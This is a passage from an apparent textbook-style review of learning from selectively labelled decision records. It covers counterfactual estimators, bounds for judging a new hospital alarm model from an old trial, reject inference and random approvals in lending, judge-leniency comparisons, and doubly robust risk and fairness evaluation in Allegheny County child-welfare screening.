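where R̂ᴹ(h) is the estimated loss with weights capped at M, Var(h) is the variance of the weighted losses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Losses run from −1 (best) to 0 (worst). Suppose one rule resembles the old one and has an estimated loss of −0.80 with a standard error of 0.01. Another relies on a few rare decisions and has an estimated loss of −0.83 with a standard error of 0.05. Plain weighting picks the second rule. With λ = 1 the totals are −0.79 and −0.78, so the penalized method picks the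 first.

The scale matters because if losses ran from 0 to 1 instead, a rule that disagreed with every logged decision would have a weight of zero on every record and therefore an estimated loss of zero, the best possible score.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. They knew the correct labels, but showed the learner only the labels that an old model had chosen at random and how many of them were wrong. The penalized method beat plain weighting on all four datasets. On one, it made 2.20 errors per item, compared with 2.81 for plain weighting and 3.45 for the old model. On another, it barely improved on plain weighting, with 0.918 errors per item compared with 0.921. A standard model trained on the correct labels made far fewer errors on the same two datasets, 1.19 and 0.22, which shows how much information is lost when a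 log contains only the results of past choices. The improvement over the old model shrank as that model's choices became less random, until the method only reproduced the old model's most likely choices.

The penalty does not fully prevent what Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call propensity overfitting. Suppose a system chooses uniformly among 100 options and gains 2 points for the right one and 1 point for any other. Every logged choice then has a propensity of 1/100. If no situation occurs twice in the log, a rule that repeats each logged choice has a weight of 100 on every record, so its estimated gain is at least 100 points, although no rule can gain more than 2. The self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of those weights, so its estimate is between 1 and 2. Training with it gave consistently better results than training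 with the conventional estimator.

### Judging a new model from an old trial

A hospital cannot easily use Stripe's method, because doctors would soon stop trusting a warning system that raised some of its alarms at random. The model's output for a given patient therefore has to be deterministic, but a trial can randomize which hospitals use which model. If two models give different outputs for a kind of patient, the trial includes such patients both with and without an alarm.

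Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, use this variation to bound the effect of a model that was not in the trial. For each kind of patient, they look for hospitals whose model gave the same output as the new model would:

- If the new model would raise no alarm, they use the outcomes of similar patients for whom no alarm sounded, including those in hospitals without a model.
- If it would raise an alarm, outcomes after alarms from an equally accurate model give the answer directly. Outcomes after alarms from a less accurate model give a lower bound, and those from a more accurate model give an upper bound.
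- If no model in the trial raised an alarm for such patients, they assume the worst possible outcome for the lower bound and the best possible one for the upper bound.

They then weight each outcome by one over the probability that the trial assigned a hospital to one of the matching groups.

The bounds rest on three assumptions besides random assignment. Outcomes must have a known minimum and maximum, as survival does. When a model raises no alarm, clinicians must act as they would without any model. And for a given output, a more accurate model must never lead to worse outcomes, since clinicians have more reason to trust it. A trial with at least two models can cast doubt on the last two assumptions. For example, suppose neither of two models would raise an alarm for certain patients, but those patients do better in the hospitals using one model than in those using the other. Then clinicians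 in at least one group are not acting as they would without a model. This could happen if staff had learned from the alarms to recognise danger signs. Even if the trial finds no such difference, the assumption may not hold for other models.

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a simulated trial of 5,000 patients, divided equally among four levels of disease risk. An alarm raises survival by at least 50 percentage points for most patients, but by little more than 10 points for those at the highest risk, whom clinicians are already watching. The following figures come from the rates built into the simulation and leave out sampling error.

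| Model | Raises alarms for patients with a risk of | Accuracy | Survival | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 32.5% | 30.0% | In the trial |
| Trial model 1 | 70% | 42.5% | 43.6% | In the trial |
| Trial model 2 | 60% or 50% | 37.5% | 56.9% | In the trial |
| New model A | 70%, 60% or 50% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4–82.5% |
| New model B | 90% or 70% | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1–62.5% |

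Model B predicts the disease best, but model A saves far more patients. The hospital can tell from the old trial that model A saves more, because the lower bound for model A is above the upper bound for model B. The bounds for B are wide because no model in the trial raised an alarm for the patients at 90% risk. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend that the original trial include several reasonably accurate models that disagree with each other, so that it covers more of what later models might do.

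The example is favourable because model A combines the alarms of two models already in the trial. The method also needs an estimate of the new model's accuracy, which treatment can distort as it distorts other records. Finally, the method applies the old trial's results to today's patients, so the bounds may no longer hold if patients' response to treatment has changed since the trial. Hospitals often want a new model because their patient population has changed.

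## Lending: learning about applicants who were refused

A payment company can let a few suspicious charges through to find out which are fraudulent. Lenders rarely do the same, because they would have to lend to people they expect to default. Most try to learn about refused applicants from records with selective labels, which show repayment only for approved applicants.

A lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay if approved, so approval is the baseline decision. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data on 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub refused 337,277 of them and issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default. Without further assumptions, the default rate if LendingClub had approved everyone could be anything from 2%, if all the refused applicants would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

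LendingClub's files also record the loan amount differently for the two groups. A refused application always shows the full amount requested, but an issued loan may show less, because the credit department sometimes reduced the amount. A borrower and a refused applicant with the same entries may therefore have requested different amounts.

A refused applicant has no repayment outcome to look up because the loan was never made, whereas a blocked charge is either fraudulent or legitimate, and the company could ask the cardholder which. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes in the same way between outcomes that exist but stay hidden and outcomes that exist only after acceptance.

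### A model that passes its test

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with high credit scores and 1,000 with low ones. It approves everyone with a high score. Loan officers interview the rest and approve the 200 who can show they have savings, but nobody records the savings.

| Applicants | Approved | Default rate if approved |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 1,000 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Low score, with savings | 200 of 200 | 15% |
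| Low score, without savings | 0 of 800 | 50% (unknown to the lender) |

A model trained on the approved loans predicts a 10% risk of default for applicants with high scores and 15% for those with low scores. Its predictions match the outcomes of approved loans that the lender kept out of the training data. The lender then replaces the loan officers with the model and approves everyone whose predicted risk is below 20%, which means all 2,000 applicants. The model predicts 250 defaults, but 530 people default, because the true risk for applicants with low scores is 43%.

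Inverse-propensity weighting would still put the risk for low scores at 15%, because the records leave out the savings that guided the officers.

If the lender uses a strict cut-off, a model can go wrong even without a hidden factor. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. The model has one parameter, which raises predicted repayment for one kind of applicant and lowers it for the other. The model starts by favouring the first kind, who are 10% of applicants, and the lender approves only them. They all repay, so retraining pushes the parameter to its upper limit. If that limit is 5, the model gives the other 90% a repayment probability of 0.7%. Further retraining cannot correct this, because the lender never approves them. A model with a separate estimate for each kind would avoid the false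 prediction, but it would have no data on the second kind.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about refused applicants, within a range that contains their true repayment probability. In their main example, the possible error from one round of retraining is proportional to the share of applicants refused times the average width of this range. A range from 0 to 1 always contains the true probability, but it offers little protection to a lender that refuses 86% of applicants, as LendingClub did. Earlier approvals can narrow the range if repayment behaviour changes little from one model to the next. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known.

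### Reject inference

Lenders more often use reject inference, which assigns estimated outcomes to refused applicants and adds them to the training data. The crudest version labels every refused applicant as a default. Hard cut-off augmentation scores refused applicants with the model trained on approved loans and labels those above a risk threshold as defaults. Parcelling groups refused applicants by predicted risk and labels a random share of each group as defaults. The lender can set this share higher than the model predicts, to allow for refused applicants being riskier.

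In the example, these methods give very different estimates for applicants with low scores.

| Method | Defaults assigned to the 800 refused | Estimated risk, all low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | – | 15% |
| Treat all as defaults | 800 | 83% |
| Hard cut-off at 30% | 0 | 3% |
| Parcelling, at the predicted risk | 120 | 15% |
| Parcelling, at three times the predicted risk | 360 | 39% |
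| Truth | 400 | 43% |

The hard cut-off makes the original error worse because it turns the model's underestimate into 800 records of people who supposedly repaid. Parcelling comes close to the truth only if the lender guesses the right multiple. Testing on approved loans would not help the lender find that multiple, since an estimate of 15% fits those loans best.

Some statistical methods try to avoid guessing by using a "shadow variable", a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examines data from a German bank that approved 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. He co-wrote a 2013 study that used this approach on the same data, but now concludes that neither this dataset nor a second, much larger one contained a usable shadow variable. A lender that selects applicants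 by default risk will use whatever predicts default, so a characteristic informative enough to help has usually influenced approval too.

Bücker also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of the target cases that a model finds. At the German bank, for example, a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right for 96% of the approved loans but would identify no defaulters.

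### Self-learning step by step

In self-learning, a model labels the cases it is most confident about, trains on them, and repeats the process. Its early mistakes become training data for later rounds, which is a particular danger when refused applicants differ from approved ones. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, adapt the procedure to reduce this danger:

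1. Train an algorithm on the approved applications to recognise unusual cases, and use it to measure how closely each refused application resembles them. Drop the least similar, for which predictions are unreliable, and the most similar, which add little information.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the approved loans and predict each remaining refused applicant's risk.
3. Label the safest α% as repaid and the riskiest αθ% as defaults, and leave the rest unlabelled. Setting θ above 1 adds more defaults than repayments, because refused applicants are probably riskier.
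4. Add the labelled cases to the training data, refit the logistic regression, and repeat with the risk thresholds from the first round. Stop when no remaining applicant passes either threshold, or after a set number of rounds.
5. Train the final scorecard on the approved loans and the labelled cases, using gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees.

With α = 2% and θ = 2, the first round would label about 360 of 18,000 refused applicants as repaid and 720 as defaults. The procedure labels applicants with logistic regression because its probabilities are better calibrated than those of gradient boosting. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, add that logistic regression, unlike decision trees, can extrapolate to applicants who don't resemble any the lender has approved.

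None of these steps gives the lender new information about repayment. In the example above, the logistic regression would give every applicant with a low score a risk of 15%, whether or not they had savings.

### Granting loans at random

The direct remedy is to approve some applicants without regard to their scores and see who repays. Both studies use data from the same online lender, named Kreditech in the first paper and Monedo in the second. The lender made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019 and approved 1,967 applications without scoring them.

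| | Approved after scoring | Refused after scoring | Approved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 39,579 | 18,047 | 1,967 |
| At least three months behind on payments | 39% | Unknown | 66% |

Monedo usually approved 20–40% of applicants. If the random sample represents the same population, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have fallen behind. (The file probably leaves out many refusals, since it contains more than twice as many approved applications as refused ones.)

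The researchers used the random loans mainly to test models trained on the other data. In 2019, Kozodoi and colleagues compared each method's AUROC, the ranking measure described earlier, on approved loans and on random loans.

| Method | AUROC, approved loans | AUROC, random loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Treat all as defaults | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| Hard cut-off | 0.730 | 0.799 |
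| Parcelling | 0.728 | 0.804 |
| Ordinary self-learning | 0.730 | 0.806 |
| Adapted self-learning | 0.736 | 0.807 |

Treating all refused applicants as defaults did serious damage, but a lender with only the first column would think it was a slight improvement. When 28 versions of self-learning were ranked on approved loans and again on random loans, the two rankings had almost exactly zero correlation. This may be partly because the versions performed so similarly that chance determined their order.

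Chance cannot be the whole explanation, because another measure, which Kozodoi and colleagues call "kickout", had a correlation of 0.41 with performance on random loans. To calculate it, the lender adds refused applicants to the test data and checks which previously approved loans the new model would reject to make room for them. If most of those loans defaulted, the new model is probably better. The lender does not need to know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, but the measure assumes that they are riskier on average. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, which tests a newer form of self-learning, finds a trade-off between a version of this measure and ordinary accuracy.

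Adapted self-learning brought a modest gain of about 60 fewer defaults per 10,000 loans than ignoring refused applicants, measured among the 30% of applicants that each model rated safest. In the 2024 study, Kozodoi and colleagues improved the method and reduced the default rate among approved applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%, averaged over approval rates of 20–40%. Only four of the nine methods they tested ranked better overall than ignoring refused applicants. Treating all refused applicants as defaults raised the default rate to 31.4%.

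In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues obtained the best results on most measures by labelling only about 9% of refused applicants. Labelling more added errors that outweighed the benefit of a more representative sample. They also found that self-learning recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost through selective labels, but helped only when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a continuing debate between specialists who attribute any benefit from the whole approach to chance and those who expect moderate improvements.

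A lender can also train on the random loans themselves. In a simpler comparison using logistic regression, Kozodoi and colleagues found that a model trained on random loans predicted better on all four of their measures than one trained on approved loans.

### Using estimated outcomes for testing

Missing outcomes for refused applicants harmed testing more than training. In one simulation, a test on approved loans predicted that 1.4% of new approvals would default, but 21% did. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore propose a Bayesian evaluation that includes refused applicants. The lender assigns each of them a random outcome, using the default probability from its existing score, and then calculates the new model's accuracy. It repeats this with fresh outcomes until the average accuracy stabilizes.

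On the Monedo data, the typical error in predicting the default rate among approved applicants fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting the approved loans gave an error of 3.2 points. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with a prediction of the missing outcomes, gave an error of 11.7 points. However, the researchers had to adapt this estimator heavily because they had no outcomes for refused applicants.

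Bayesian evaluation depends on the old score being roughly right about refused applicants. In the example with unrecorded savings, it would draw defaults for 15% of the refused applicants and confirm the false estimate. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so hidden information probably mattered less there than at a bank where staff often overrule the score. In simulations with many such overrides, the method became less accurate but was still much better than testing on approved loans alone.

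### What the better evaluation earns and the random loans cost

To estimate profit, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 with 17.33% interest, figures taken from the American market. If the lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes, the expected profit on a loan with default risk p is

375 × 1.1733 × (1 − 0.5p) − 375.

This is zero when the risk is about 29.5%. A lender that underestimates the risk of the next applicants in line will approve too many of them and lose money. Using Bayesian evaluation to choose the approval rate raised profit by $29.27 per loan, an improvement of about 8% according to the paper.

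That description is doubtful. The $29.27 is 7.8% of the $375 lent, not of the profit, which is about $12 on a loan with a 24% risk. The $29.27 also conflicts with the paper's maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. The paper gives the gain from self-learning as $2.97 per loan, which matches its advantage over reweighting. The same formula gives a gain of $3.89 over ignoring refused applicants. By any of these figures, better evaluation was worth several times as much as reject inference.

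The formula also gives a rough cost for the random loans. At a 66% default rate, the lender loses about $80 per loan, or about $158,000 on all 1,967. The total is $44,000 if the lender loses 30% of the debt on a default, and $272,000 if it loses 70%. These figures are probably too high for Monedo, because on the same assumptions it would have lost about $21 on each of its ordinary loans, which had a 39% default rate. The extra cost of the experiment is also a little smaller than the total, since Monedo would have approved some of these applicants anyway.

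At $3.89 per loan, self-learning would take about 40,600 loans to earn back $158,000, slightly more than the number of ordinary loans in the dataset. The method can run without the random loans, but they were needed to show that it worked and that most of the alternatives did not. The calculation leaves out the effects on borrowers. About 1,300 of the people who received random loans fell at least three months behind, and some of them might have been better off with a refusal.

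### Applicants just below the cut-off

A lender can reduce the cost by limiting random approvals to applicants it would otherwise narrowly refuse. On the assumptions above, a loan with a 35% risk loses about $12, compared with $80 for the average random loan. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports an experiment in which a South African lender that charged about 200% interest a year randomly reconsidered some applicants it had narrowly rejected. The reconsidered applicants were better off on a wide range of measures, and there was some evidence that the loans were profitable, so the old cut-off may have been too strict. However, the lender cannot infer from this result how applicants far below the cut-off would have fared.

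Even if one lender approves applicants at random, credit scores can themselves cause defaults. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) studies an American scoring rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. An inquiry that falls just outside that period is counted separately, which lowers the person's score by five points on average without changing their credit report. The lower score raised the default rate over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier negative marks on their records, but had no effect on people with clean records.

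For the first group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. A randomly approved borrower with a low score still faces the effects of that score elsewhere, so her outcome is not what it would have been without the score. They also show that a company has reason to limit the defaults its scores cause if it wants accurate forecasts, but not if it wants only to separate defaulters from other borrowers, because those defaults make the separation look better.

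### Lenient and strict judges

Courts have the same problem when they decide whom to release before trial. A judge can find out whether a defendant misses court or commits a new crime only if she releases him. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the judge may also have relied on information missing from the records. Judges do not release defendants at random, but courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others.

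*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences in leniency between judges to compare a model with human decisions. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court or reoffend. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 do. An analyst ranks the lenient judge's 90 by the model's predicted risk and removes the 20 riskiest. If those 20 include 10 of the 18 who missed court or reoffended, 8 remain among the other 70. At the strict judge's release rate, the model would then have led to 8 failures instead of 12. The analyst has a recorded outcome for everyone in the comparison because the lenient judge released all 90.

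The comparison assumes that the two judges' defendants are similar, which is plausible only if the judges sat in the same court at about the same time. It also assumes that judges affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people. If the lenient judge orders more supervision for those he releases, part of the difference may be due to supervision. The result applies to a combination of judge and model, because the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained stay in jail even if the model would have released them.

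In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to arrests in New York City. They estimated that releasing defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. A lender could make the same comparison if it assigned applications to its loan officers at random. It would learn about applicants whom only the lenient officers approve, but nothing about those whom every officer refuses.

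## Child welfare: estimating risk without intervention from case records

American child welfare hotlines receive more than four million calls a year from teachers, doctors, police officers and others who suspect child abuse or neglect. A screener decides, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator to the family. Agencies cannot visit every family, and if the screener closes a case, or "screens it out", the family may never learn about the call.

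A child welfare agency can check any family's file for later calls, whereas a lender has no repayment record for the people it refused. But if the agency investigated a family, the investigation may have changed the outcome, as aspirin may have for the women who took it.

Coston and colleagues used case records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to estimate E[Y0|X], here the risk that a child will be reported again within six months (a re-referral) if nobody investigates. Earlier research had predicted placement in foster care, but the records show that outcome only for families under investigation, so they can't be used to estimate the risk of placement without an investigation.

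### Three assumptions

Here T = 1 means that the agency investigates a call, and e(X) is the propensity for an investigation. Estimating E[Y0|X] from case records requires three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** Y = T · Y1 + (1 − T) · Y0. The outcome on file is the one that belongs to the decision the screener took, and investigating one family does not affect another's outcome. Coston and colleagues gave all children in a family the same decision.
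- **Exchangeability:** Y0 ⊥ T | X. Among calls with the same recorded features, the screener's decision was unrelated to whether a re-referral would have followed without an investigation.
- **Positivity:** e(X) < 1. Every kind of call had some chance of going uninvestigated.

Together they give

E[Y0 | X] = E[Y0 | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

Exchangeability justifies the first step, and consistency justifies the second. Positivity ensures there are uninvestigated calls of every kind to average over. An analyst can therefore fit an ordinary model to the uninvestigated calls alone. This was unsafe in the hospital examples because doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for their choices, which exchangeability rules out.

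No test on the records can confirm exchangeability. Coston and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable here because the data include the type of allegation and the screener's ratings of risk and danger, which cover most of what screeners use.

Positivity fails when the law requires a particular decision. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), for example, studied a Colorado county where workers must investigate any clear allegation of sexual abuse. Coston and colleagues suggest dropping calls whose decision is nearly certain, since screeners don't need a score for them.

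A scoring tool can also weaken positivity, which requires that some high-scoring calls go uninvestigated. Allegheny County's tool recommends investigating the highest-scoring calls by default, but supervisors overrode about a quarter of these recommendations in early research cited by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). These overrides help preserve positivity, but supervisors presumably had reasons for them. Exchangeability fails if those reasons are related to the child's risk and missing from the file.

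### Three estimators and a thousand calls

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls, of which 400 allege violence. Screeners investigate three-quarters of those and a fifth of the rest.

| | Alleging violence | Other concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 400 | 600 |
| Re-referrals among investigated calls | 60 of 300 (20%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Re-referrals among uninvestigated calls | 50 of 100 (50%) | 96 of 480 (20%) |

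Under the three assumptions, if nobody had investigated any of these calls, there would have been 200 + 120 = 320 re-referrals, a rate of 32%. The observed rate is lower, at 21.8%, because investigations prevented some re-referrals. The rate among uninvestigated calls, 25.2%, is also too low, because screeners had sent most of the allegations of violence for investigation.

The plug-in estimator fits a model ŝ₀ to the uninvestigated calls, predicts the risk of every call, and averages the predictions:

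(1/n) · Σᵢ ŝ₀(Xᵢ).

The inverse-propensity estimator weights the uninvestigated calls so that they represent all calls:

(1/n) · Σᵢ Yᵢ · (1 − Tᵢ) / (1 − ê(Xᵢ)).

This is the weighting that a payment company applies to the charges it releases, except that no computer logged the probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate them. The doubly robust estimator starts from the plug-in prediction and uses the weighted errors on uninvestigated calls to correct it. It averages the value

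φᵢ = ŝ₀(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − ŝ₀(Xᵢ)) · (1 − Tᵢ) / (1 − ê(Xᵢ)).

Take a call that alleges violence, and suppose the outcome model wrongly gives it a risk of 40% instead of 50%. The chance that such a call goes uninvestigated is 25%, so its weight is 4. If nobody investigated and a re-referral followed, φ = 0.4 + 4 × (1 − 0.4) = 2.8. If nobody investigated and no re-referral followed, φ = 0.4 + 4 × (0 − 0.4) = −1.2. If the agency did investigate, φ is simply the prediction, 0.4. None of these numbers is a sensible probability for one family, but their average over the 400 calls is

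(50 × 2.8 − 50 × 1.2 + 300 × 0.4) / 400 = 50%,

which is the correct risk despite the faulty model. The next table shows the estimates for all 1,000 calls when the outcome model makes this error, when the propensity model wrongly puts the chance of investigation for allegations of violence at 50% instead of 75%, or both.

| Error in | Plug-in | Inverse-propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
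| Neither model | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Outcome model | 28% | 32% | 32% |
| Propensity model | 32% | 22% | 32% |
| Both models | 28% | 22% | 30% |

The doubly robust estimate is right if either model is right. When both are wrong, its error depends on the product of their errors, so two moderate errors tend to have little effect. Even with flexible models, the estimate has the ordinary sampling error, proportional to 1/√n, and a valid confidence interval in large samples if each model's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4) and the analyst fits the models on separate data. A hidden confounder would still bias the estimate, because both models would leave it out.

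### How a test can pick the wrong model

Analysts can use the same φ values to test any risk model. For example, to estimate what a model's recall would be if nobody investigated, they add up φ over the calls the model flags as high-risk and divide by the total φ over all calls.

Three models predict risk for the thousand calls. Model A, trained on all observed outcomes, predicts a risk of 27.5% for allegations of violence and 18% for other concerns. Model B predicts 40% and 20%, and model C predicts 50% and 25%. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) gap, in percentage points, between each model's predictions and the actual rates.

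| Model | Observed outcomes, all calls | Uninvestigated calls only | Without investigation, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| B | 8.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| C | 15.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

A different model scores best on each test. Model C looks worst on observed outcomes only because investigations prevented re-referrals. On uninvestigated calls, model B narrowly beats model C. Model B's errors are on allegations of violence, which make up 40% of all calls but only 17% of uninvestigated ones. A screener needs predictions for all calls before anyone decides whether to investigate, and model C is best for that. The doubly robust test would show this, because it weights each uninvestigated allegation of violence by 4 and each of the other uninvestigated calls by 1.25.

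Coston and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 100,000 artificial cases for which they knew both Y0 and Y1. Treatment cut everyone's risk by 90%, and 71% of one group and 40% of another received it. The observed event rate was 17%, but it would have been 40% with no treatment. A model trained on all cases did better than a model trained on untreated cases when both were tested on observed outcomes, but worse when they were tested on the true values of Y0. The doubly robust test gave results closest to those from the true values. Conditions favoured it because the outcome and propensity models both had the correct mathematical form, which nobody can guarantee with real records.

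### The Allegheny County results

Coston and colleagues then trained two models on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, using over 1,000 features that described each call and the criminal justice, child welfare and behavioural health histories of the people involved. They trained the "observational" model on all the calls and the "counterfactual" model only on calls that nobody investigated.

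On observed outcomes, the observational model seemed better, and the counterfactual model seemed to overestimate risk. On uninvestigated calls alone, the two performed about equally well. In the doubly robust test, the counterfactual model separated high-risk from low-risk calls better and was well calibrated, while the observational model underestimated the risk without investigation.

No true counterfactual outcomes were available to confirm the reversal, and the test depends on the model it favours. φ is the counterfactual model's prediction for every investigated call, and only data from uninvestigated calls can correct that prediction. If screeners investigated families who were riskier in some unrecorded way, both the model and the test would understate the risk.

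Coston and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. Social workers decide in turn whether to investigate, offer services and place the child outside the home. If they judge risk competently, the children they placed should score highest and screened-out children lowest. The counterfactual model's scores followed this order, but the observational model gave high scores to a larger share of screened-out children than of any other group.

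They also used the re-referral scores to predict placement. The counterfactual model had an AUROC of 0.62, while the observational model's was 0.48, slightly worse than the 0.50 expected from random scores. At the time, the county was investigating about half of all calls. If it had chosen that half by the counterfactual score, it would have investigated 73% of the cases that ended in placement. With the observational score, it would have screened out nearly 50% of those placement cases, about as many as with random selection.

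This check uses outcomes from investigated families, which the counterfactual model had not trained on, so it is more independent than the doubly robust test, but it is still indirect. If callers and social workers share a prejudice against certain families, those families will have more re-referrals and placements, and a model could predict both well without predicting harm. An AUROC of 0.62 is also modest. The evidence against the observational model is stronger than the evidence that the counterfactual model is good enough to use.

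### Equal error rates on the wrong outcome

Analysts often check a model's fairness by comparing its error rates across groups, and treatment can distort those rates too. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that predicts which pupils will fail an exam and offers them tutoring. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend.

Suppose 20 of 100 boys and 20 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, and the model identifies all 40. The 20 boys get tutors and pass, and the 20 girls don't and fail. Judged by observed outcomes, the model's false positive rate is 20% for boys, because it flagged 20 of the 100 who passed, and 0% for girls, because it flagged none of the 80 who passed. The model looks biased against boys even though it correctly predicted who would fail without a tutor. It can also look biased in this way if both groups get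 tutoring but the tutoring works only for boys.

Similarly, in Allegheny County, the counterfactual model looked badly calibrated by race when tested on observed outcomes, because the agency was more likely to intervene with Black families and the interventions reduced their re-referrals. In the doubly robust test, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families.

Coston and colleagues prove that equal rates on observed outcomes imply equal rates on Y0 only when differences between the groups in treatment and in its results cancel exactly. They see no reason to expect this balance condition to hold where one group is more likely to receive treatment at the same level of risk. The proof does not require exchangeability, although their estimators do.

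Correcting a model on observed outcomes can therefore make it less fair. In the artificial data, people who needed help, meaning those who would have the event without treatment, had an average score of 0.50 in both groups. A standard adjustment to equalise observed error rates lowered this to 0.42 in the group more likely to get treatment and 0.36 in the group less likely to get it. Coston and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on the Allegheny data, where the rates were already balanced by race.

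Other researchers use "counterfactual fairness" to mean that a decision should be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. Coston and colleagues argue that this standard can do harm here. If a girl is likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy, scoring her as though she had always been a boy could deny her the tutor she needs.

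### Information that the tool may not use

Runtime confounding occurs when the training data contain every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but the model cannot use some of them when it makes a prediction. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, give the example of the call itself, which the case-management software could not analyse while the screener was working. Race is another example, since screeners may have taken it into account but a public agency may not want it in the score. An agency may also leave out information to keep the model simple and interpretable.

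Developers usually leave these factors out of training as well. In the example of 1,000 calls, suppose the tool cannot use the allegation and the calls otherwise look alike. A model trained on uninvestigated calls without using the allegation gives each call a risk of 25.2%, although the average risk without investigation is 32%.

The remedy has two stages. Let V stand for the features available at prediction time and Z for the unavailable ones.

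1. Using V and Z, fit an outcome model to the cases that received the decision of interest, and fit a propensity model to all cases. Calculate φ for every case.
2. Fit the final model to these φ values, using only V.

In the example, the φ values average 50% for allegations of violence and 20% for the rest, so the final model gives every call a score of 32%. This is less informative than a score that uses the allegation, but it is right on average, and a screener who has heard the call knows whether it alleges violence.

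A simpler plug-in version fits the final model to the outcome model's first-stage predictions instead of φ. Its error includes the full error of the outcome model, which may be large if Z is complex, such as the text of a call. The doubly robust version adds only the product of the outcome and propensity errors to the error that would remain if Y0 were visible for everyone. The proof requires the analyst to fit the two first-stage models and the final model on separate parts of the data.

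In one simulation with 500 features, 100 of them unavailable at prediction time, the mean squared error was 16.6 for the usual practice, 12.3 for the plug-in version and 11.1 for the doubly robust version. The usual practice can still be the most accurate when the unavailable features matter little, because it requires less estimation. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) therefore recommends building all three models and comparing them with a doubly robust test.

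Coston and colleagues also tried the methods on the Allegheny calls, treating race and the allegations as the unavailable factors. This time the decision was whether to investigate, and they predicted whether a family would be offered services if the agency did. The estimated mean squared error fell from 0.290 with the usual practice to 0.249 with the plug-in version and 0.248 with the doubly robust one. The two-stage methods removed a bias, and the improvement is statistically clear, but their scores predict little better than giving every family a 50% chance, which would have an error of exactly 0.25.

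### What the tools in use predict

Allegheny County has used a scoring tool since August 2016, and the original version predicted something close to the target in Coston and colleagues' first study. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), that version calculated the risk of placement within two years if the agency investigated and the risk of re-referral within two years if it did not. Screeners saw only the highest score among the children on the call. Subtracting one risk from the other would not have given the benefit of investigating, because the two risks were for different outcomes.

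The county dropped the re-referral model after November 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that a high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute with frequent calls about the same issue. Racial disproportion was also greatest at the incoming-call stage, so a model of future calls tended to overrepresent Black children. In a comparison with hospital injury records, the re-referral score added nothing to the placement score. These objections are to re-referral as a sign of harm, so they apply equally to Coston and colleagues' model, however well it estimates Y0.

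The revised tool predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Its developers trained it only on investigated calls, which supplied 45,801 of the 82,211 available child records. The score therefore estimates the risk of removal if the call is investigated. A low score may mean that the child is in little danger, or that the family has serious problems that services following an investigation would solve without a removal. Closing the case of a family with such problems because of its low score would repeat the mistake of sending home pneumonia patients who have asthma.

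Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge a related concern, that the tool may predict what the agency will do instead of what will happen to the child. They found that the odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk call as after other calls, which suggests that the score tracks harm. They used cancer as a placebo outcome, since maltreatment does not cause it. Across all children, the association with cancer could be due to chance, but for non-Black children the odds were 1.68 times as high and the 95% interval excluded 1. The score may therefore also reflect general ill health or hospital use.

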